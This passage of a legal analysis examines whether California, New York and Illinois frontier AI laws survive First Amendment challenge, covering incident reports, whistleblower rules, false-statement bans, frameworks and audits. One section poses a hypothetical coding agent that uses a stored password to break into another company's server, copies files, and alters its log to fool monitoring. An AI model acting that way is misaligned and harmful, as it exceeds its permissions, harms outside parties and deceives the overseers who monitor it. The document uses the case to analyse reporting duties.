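The court did not decide whether the SEC could publish the holdings, because the fund might still have obtained an exemption. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it (Stride, 2011, *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court*).

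The same court was much less lenient when a required report stigmatized the company. A federal law made some companies state, in a report to the SEC and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2014 the court held that this requirement violated the First Amendment. It did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied, because the requirement failed even intermediate scrutiny. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Name and Shame No More* (2014) quotes the court's worry that Congress could otherwise make companies disclose their board members' politics in annual reports. Having companies file the statement with a regulator did not make the requirement constitutional, although the public could also read the statement.

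A disclosure requirement can violate the First Amendment even if the filings are meant to stay confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the Attorney General the names and addresses of their major donors. California had promised to keep the lists confidential but had mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of them online. The Court applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a substantial relation to an important interest and narrow tailoring, though not the least restrictive means. The rule failed this test because California collected the lists from every charity but hardly ever used them to investigate fraud.

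That case concerned the freedom to associate, since donors may fear harassment if their names become public. An incident report does not expose anyone's supporters, so the ruling does not apply directly, but its reasoning about tailoring still matters. A developer files an incident report only after a particular event, but files in-house summaries every quarter whether or not anything has happened. If officials did not read the summaries, a challenger would compare them to California's unused donor lists.

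### Oregon's drug-price reports

The most important recent case is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires a drug maker to file a report when the price of a drug that costs at least $100 a month rises by 10 percent or more in a year. The report covers sales, profits and costs, and must include a "narrative description and explanation" of the factors behind the increase. A state agency posts most of this online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. By December 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and the agency had released none of them.

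The trial judge refused to apply Zauderer review because the law made companies justify themselves on a controversial topic. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead and ruled against Oregon, finding that the state had not shown that the law would directly advance its goals or was narrowly tailored. The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. It classified the reports as commercial speech about particular products and upheld them under intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether Zauderer review would have been enough. According to Philomath News, the court said it was "common sense" that collecting and publishing price information would advance the state's aim. A state could make the same argument for incident reports, since officials need to hear about an emergency before they can respond to it.

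Judge Lucy Koh, writing for the majority, also doubted whether courts should begin by asking if a report to government is commercial speech. Courts developed the tests for commercial speech in cases about advertising. Applied strictly, those tests could give a company more protection for explaining a price rise in an annual report than in a television advertisement. Koh preferred to reserve strict scrutiny for reporting requirements that force a company to make a political or ideological statement. She thought *NetChoice* and *X Corp.* would have the same outcome under that approach, because the companies in those cases had to give subjective opinions on fraught political issues.

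She found support in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised went to charity. The Court suggested that the state could instead publish the financial forms that fundraisers filed with it. Having to report facts to an official may therefore burden a company less than having to tell the public directly, even if the public later reads the same facts.

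Koh did not adopt her preferred approach because Oregon won either way, and so the approach does not bind later judges. The climate ruling of November 2026 suggests they may not follow it. The majority in that case applied strict scrutiny because it considered Scope 3 emissions figures noncommercial, even though companies file the figures with the state and they contain no political opinion. The drug makers have also asked the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*, according to Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*.

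Incident reports should survive a First Amendment challenge under either approach. They describe a failure of the developer's own product, much like the injury reports that medical device makers send to the Food and Drug Administration. Koh listed those device reports among the ordinary reports that modern government relies on. She also quoted a First Circuit opinion that counted spill and accident reporting requirements among thousands of routine rules that need no extensive First Amendment analysis.

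The summaries of in-house risk are harder to defend. They contain forecasts and may concern models that the company never sells, which weakens the argument that they are commercial speech. In *NetChoice*, Judge Smith applied strict scrutiny to risk assessments even though they were confidential. But the state has no obvious substitute for the summaries, because outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only in-house. Voluntary publication would work only if companies chose to describe their most secret systems. If strict scrutiny applied, the confidential summaries would therefore be more likely to survive than the public ones.

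### Whistleblower rules

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may make a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the act has been violated. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists. SB 1047 covered more people, including contractors, corporate officers and some unpaid advisers.

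The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision. Employees in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, which protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

SB 53's ban on retaliation regulates conduct, because dismissing or demoting someone is not speech. The ban protects the employee's speech, though a developer could object that it applies because of what the employee said. It would be harder to defend if a court treated a developer's public criticism of an employee as retaliation, since a penalty would then restrict the developer's own speech.

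The limit on gag clauses regulates contracts. A developer can still forbid staff to give trade secrets to competitors, but it can't use an employment contract to stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. The rule doesn't require the company to say anything, and a court would probably apply rational basis review.

The duty to notify staff of their rights does compel speech. A developer can comply by displaying a notice at work or by sending one each year and having employees acknowledge it. Employers defeated a similar duty in *National Association of Manufacturers v. NLRB* (2013), when the D.C. Circuit blocked a federal rule that made them display a poster about union rights. The court relied on a labor statute but drew on First Amendment cases, and it refused to apply *Zauderer* because the poster had nothing to do with deceiving customers. A year later, the full court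 abandoned the view that *Zauderer* covers only deception. California also lets developers word the notice themselves. A court would still have to decide whether a notice to employees counts as commercial speech. If it struck down the notice requirement, the retaliation ban would remain intact.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each employee who uses it monthly updates on any investigation. These updates are compelled speech too, but they concern the company's own actions and go only to the employee who made the report.

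A developer challenging California's risk summaries might argue that these protections for employees who speak voluntarily are a less restrictive way to learn about danger. The state could answer that employees take some personal risk in coming forward and usually do so only when something already looks wrong, and that officials also need routine information.

### The ban on false statements

The ban on materially false or misleading statements restricts speech rather than compelling it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that criminalized lying about receiving military medals and refused to recognize a general First Amendment exception for falsehoods. States can still punish fraud, which normally requires a knowing falsehood about something important, an intent to mislead, and a listener who relies on it.

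A developer can violate the bans on false or misleading statements in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act without knowing that its statement is false and without anyone relying on it. A literally true statement can also be misleading. The exemption protects only statements that were both honest and reasonable, so a developer could face a penalty for an honest statement that a judge found unreasonable. Neither act specifies who has to prove good faith. SB 1047's ban was narrower, covering only statements about the developer's safety protocol that already violated another state law.

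The constitutional risk of banning false statements depends mainly on who hears them. The state can safely punish a false incident report, because governments have long punished lies to officials, and the lead opinion in *Alvarez* accepted such laws. It can also punish false claims to customers about a model's safeguards, which are misleading commercial speech. The ban goes furthest beyond fraud when an executive says at a legislative hearing or in a public debate that the chance of losing control of AI is negligible. Strict scrutiny would probably apply, and a court would have to decide whether a forecast that experts dispute is false.

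A court could avoid much of that problem by borrowing a rule from securities law. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that speakers can be liable to investors for stating an opinion they don't hold, or for leaving out facts about its basis when the omission makes the opinion misleading. Under that rule, an executive who called the risk negligible while hiding an alarming test result could be liable, but not one who disclosed the result and disagreed with most experts about its meaning.

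### An agent breaks into another company's server

Suppose a large developer uses a coding agent on its own computers. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its security team discovers that the agent has found a stored password, logged in to another company's server without permission and copied some files. Nobody asked it to do this, and nobody is hurt.

Under SB 1047, the developer would probably have had to tell the Attorney General by 9 a.m. on Thursday, because the agent acted autonomously and its break-in to other systems arguably showed an increased risk of a serious cyberattack. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the break-in alone is not reportable because it involved no model weights, no injury, and far less than $1 billion in damage.

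Suppose the team finds that the agent also altered its activity log to fool the developer's monitoring software. That is deception, so the event becomes reportable in both states if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This could be true even if the agent was taking part in a hacking test, because a test designed to elicit hacking is not necessarily designed to elicit deception of the developer. The developer would have 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York's 72 hours would begin when the developer determined that a critical safety incident had occurred or had enough facts to reasonably believe one had, which might be later than Monday.

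The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If the agent had shut down a hospital's server without deceiving its developer, neither statute would require an urgent warning until someone was hurt, although other laws might.

Neither act would require the developer to tell the public about the incident. If the developer reassessed the risk of using the agent in-house, it would have to include the assessment in a confidential summary. If it failed to report the incident, a covered employee in California could report the failure to the Attorney General.

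Both states' reporting forms must have fields for the date, a short description, whether the incident involved in-house use, and "the reasons the incident qualifies". The first three are facts, but the last would require the developer to explain why the altered log demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which it could plausibly call a compelled opinion. A developer that thinks the incident doesn't qualify need not file, but it risks a penalty if the Attorney General disagrees, so it may file anyway and state a conclusion it doubts.

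*Stolfi* helps the states here, because Oregon's drug makers also had to explain themselves and still lost their challenge. The states could reduce the problem further by letting a developer mark an incident as one that "may qualify" and describe only what the agent did. Even if a developer won this argument, a court could strike that one question and leave the rest of the report in place.

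## Duties that join conduct to speech: keeping to a published framework, and outside audits

Incident reporting duties could survive a ruling against frontier AI frameworks because they don't depend on the frameworks, but other duties do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which puts a conduct duty and a disclosure duty in the same sentence. So the newer laws still regulate conduct, although each developer writes its own rules. Illinois has since added a yearly outside audit.

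### Penalties for breaking one's own framework

In California, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can face the same civil penalty as one that fails to publish it. The amended RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same words. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, but neither state's Attorney General has to prove that the violation hurt anyone or made a disaster more likely.

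Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give outside testers two weeks with any model that passes a certain biology threshold before selling it. Then a rival announces a release, and the developer cuts the testing to three days and sells its model. The developer has broken the law in both states, even if the model is harmless. If it had promised only three days of testing, the sale would have complied.

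SB 1047 also required developers to follow their own safety documents. According to *Guide to SB 1047* by the blogger thezvi, the document had to include this requirement explicitly. But the state's standards of reasonable care and unreasonable risk applied whatever the document promised, so a developer that promised and completed three days of testing might still have broken the law. The newer laws hold developers only to their own standards. They are stricter in one respect, because SB 1047 allowed civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat.

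A developer can also change its framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but neither law expressly makes it wait for publication before acting on the change. It could arguably weaken its testing rule, release the model the next day and publish the justification four weeks later. The state would reply that the published version binds the developer until it publishes another. On either reading, the main burden of lowering a standard is having to justify the change publicly, so the conduct duty gets much of its force from the disclosure duty.

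### An advertised promise or a compelled one

The state's best argument is that companies can already be held liable for breaking promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised a source anonymity and then named him. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect them from damages, because they had taken on the obligation themselves.

California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 is an even closer comparison. It requires commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy covering listed topics, and it penalizes operators who break their own policies knowingly, or negligently and materially. SB 53 has the same structure, except that its penalty clause doesn't require the state to prove knowledge or negligence.

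A developer would answer that the newspapers in *Cohen* chose to make a promise, while SB 53 requires a framework and then penalizes departures from it. On this view, California used compelled speech to control how companies handle dangerous models. The developer would quote Judge Smith's warning in *NetChoice* that a state cannot protect a speech requirement by bundling it with conduct rules. It could add that the law discourages voluntary speech. Before SB 53, a company could publish an ambitious safety goal and miss it without breaking a frontier AI law. Now, if the company puts that goal in its framework, the Attorney General may be able to enforce it.

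These arguments address different duties. To win a penalty for a broken commitment, the state must prove what the company did, such as ending the tests early. A court would probably treat that as a case about conduct and apply rational basis review. The developer's objection is much stronger against the duty to write and publish the framework. The comparison to privacy policies helps the state less there, because those policies mostly describe what a website does with its users' data, while a framework also contains judgments about catastrophic risk.

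Some commitments concern speech. If a developer promises in its framework that a model will refuse questions about growing pathogens, a penalty for breaking that promise would enforce a limit on the model's outputs. The developer might call that censorship, but it would have set the limit itself, with the state choosing only the topic.

### The incentive to write vaguely

A developer can be penalized for breaking any definite commitment in its framework, so a careful lawyer would recommend vaguer wording. For example, a promise to involve outside testers "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise of two weeks of outside testing, which is easy to enforce.

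The possibility of private lawsuits in California is another reason for developers to promise less in their frameworks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private suits over violations, while California's SB 53 reserves its civil penalties to the Attorney General but has no comparable disclaimer. A customer who lost money might therefore try to sue under California's general law against unfair competition, though it is uncertain whether a court would allow this.

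But companies also have reasons to write detailed frameworks. Business customers may want specific commitments, and a company that uses one document in both states has to meet New York's more demanding standard of detail.

If a framework contains no definite promises, the state has to argue that the document itself is inadequate. Both laws penalize a developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", so New York could claim that a vague account of thresholds is not detailed enough. California's case would be weaker because SB 53 requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each topic. The state could also use the ban on misleading statements if a company's vague wording hid what it did.

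Enforcing the law against vague frameworks makes it more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. An official who rejects a framework as too vague is judging the content of compelled speech, and one who says what would be acceptable comes close to dictating it. Asking for facts, such as which tests a company runs, how long they last and who can stop a release, would reduce that risk and make the conduct duty easier to enforce.

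### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. It copies California's ten topics, including the word "approaches", and New York's penalties of $1 million and $3 million.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. California considered requiring them, and Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (August 2025) lists an audit section in the version of SB 53 it examined, but the final act has none. Developers in both states only have to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. But a developer that commits to a yearly audit in its framework must have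 one, because it has a duty to follow that framework.

The Illinois audit provisions combine several duties.

| What a large developer must do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|
| Hire an independent auditor every year, with no financial ties and no payment that depends on the results | Conduct |
| Give the auditor all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents | Conduct |
| Keep the unredacted audit report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards | Conduct |
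| Publish a high-level summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report | Disclosure, in the developer's words |
| Publish the report itself, with redactions | Disclosure, in the auditor's words |
| Send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General | Disclosure to officials |

Summaries of the law differ on what the auditor checks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes an audit of compliance with the act's requirements, while DLA Piper (2026) limits the audit to the section on frameworks. The act's text supports DLA Piper's reading, although that section also covers transparency reports, summaries of in-house risk and false statements. The audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection. The auditor reviews compliance and internal controls but does not have to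 test a model, so the audit need not include the "independent inspections of AI systems" mentioned in the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit from 2026, covering the bill's bar on releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The auditor would have had to judge how dangerous a model was, a harder job than in Illinois, where an auditor can mostly compare a company's promises with its records.

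An Illinois audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. This makes the audit report more factual and easier to defend under the First Amendment, but it makes the audit a weaker safety check. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended, but in Illinois the developer decides what is intended. A company with a poor framework could follow it exactly and get a clean report.

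### Who is speaking in an audit report

The duty to undergo an audit raises little First Amendment concern. Public companies have long had to hire outside accountants and open their books to them, and a developer can likewise open its records to a safety auditor without saying anything to the public. The developer might object to paying for someone else's criticism, citing *United States v. United Foods* (2001), in which the Supreme Court struck down a fee that mushroom growers had to pay for generic advertising. But that fee was mainly meant to fund speech, while the audit is mainly meant to check compliance.

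Requiring publication is riskier for the state. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court blocked an order requiring a utility to include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. A developer would argue that Illinois likewise makes it distribute an outsider's words. The state could answer that the consumer group was free to argue about energy policy, whereas the auditor reports on whether the company followed its own rules. The developer can also publish a reply.

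An auditor's finding that a company skipped a promised test resembles the emissions figures that the Ninth Circuit allowed in *Sanchez*. Assessing internal controls and recommending improvements involve more judgment. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI safety has no standards as settled as those for auditing accounts, so two competent auditors might disagree.

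Cooley compares the audit to those required by two laws it calls content regimes, the European Union's Digital Services Act and South Carolina's design code for children. The comparison would help a challenger relying on *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, but the Illinois auditor does not examine how a company treats other people's posts.

### Whether the conduct duties work without publication

If a court struck down only the duty to publish, all three statutes would still be coherent as written. Each defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", which does not require publication. Developers would still have to write, implement and comply with a framework, and the penalty for breaking it would remain. It is less clear how anyone outside the company would discover a violation.

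| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express way for officials to see an unpublished framework | None | The AI office can require developers to send it | None, but the auditor can see it |
| Other sources of evidence named in the law | Covered employees | None comparable | Covered employees and the audit report |
| Severability rule | Saves whatever can take effect alone | Limits a ruling to the clause or part directly involved | Adopts the state's general severability rule |

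California's law would lose the most. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for the unredacted safety document, but SB 53 does not. The state would have to rely on its general investigative powers and on employees willing to report violations. A developer could also weaken an unpublished framework without having to justify the change to anyone outside the company.

Despite SB 53's severability clause, a court would still ask whether the legislature would have wanted the rest of the act without the publication duty. SB 253's clause did not settle severability in *Sanchez* either. A challenger would point to the act's title, which begins with "Transparency", and to its stated aim of informing the public. California could reply with the bill's history. The version that Stanford Law School examined would have required developers to publish assessments of in-house risk, but the final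 act requires them to send confidential summaries to officials instead. So on at least one subject the legislature preferred confidential reporting to none, and a court might infer that it would also have preferred an unpublished framework to none.

New York could repair much of the damage with a rule requiring developers to send their frameworks to the AI office. But while the act exempts incident reports and in-house risk summaries from public records requests, it does not exempt frameworks submitted this way. Unless another exemption applied, the public might still get a copy, and a developer could argue that the rule restored publication indirectly.

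Illinois's arrangement would hold up best in court. It penalizes developers separately for failing to have an audit and for failing to publish the report, and it requires them to give officials access to the redacted report on request. A court could strike down the duty to post the report online and leave the audit and access requirements in place. However, Illinois has its own confidentiality problem, because its public records exemption covers only the unredacted report.

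An audit requirement can also remain law after regulators stop enforcing it. The SEC's rule required some companies to get an outside audit. After the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule's "conflict free" statement in 2014, SEC officials excused companies from the audit unless they chose to call their products conflict free.

All of this assumes that the court objects to publication. If it objected to making companies put any opinions in writing, keeping the framework private might not save the requirement, since the reports in *NetChoice* were not public either. The states' best comparison would be food safety. Federal law requires many food manufacturers to identify hazards in a written plan, follow the plan and show it to inspectors on request. This looks much more like supervision of a factory than compelled speech. A requirement to keep an AI framework on the same terms would have a good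 chance of surviving, even though AI hazards are harder to predict.

A court could also strike down a single topic, most likely thresholds. All three laws tie the next topic, mitigations, to the results of assessments made under the thresholds topic. Without thresholds, a developer would still have to follow its commitments on cybersecurity, governance and incident response, but the law would no longer require it to have a rule for when a model is too dangerous to release without more protection.
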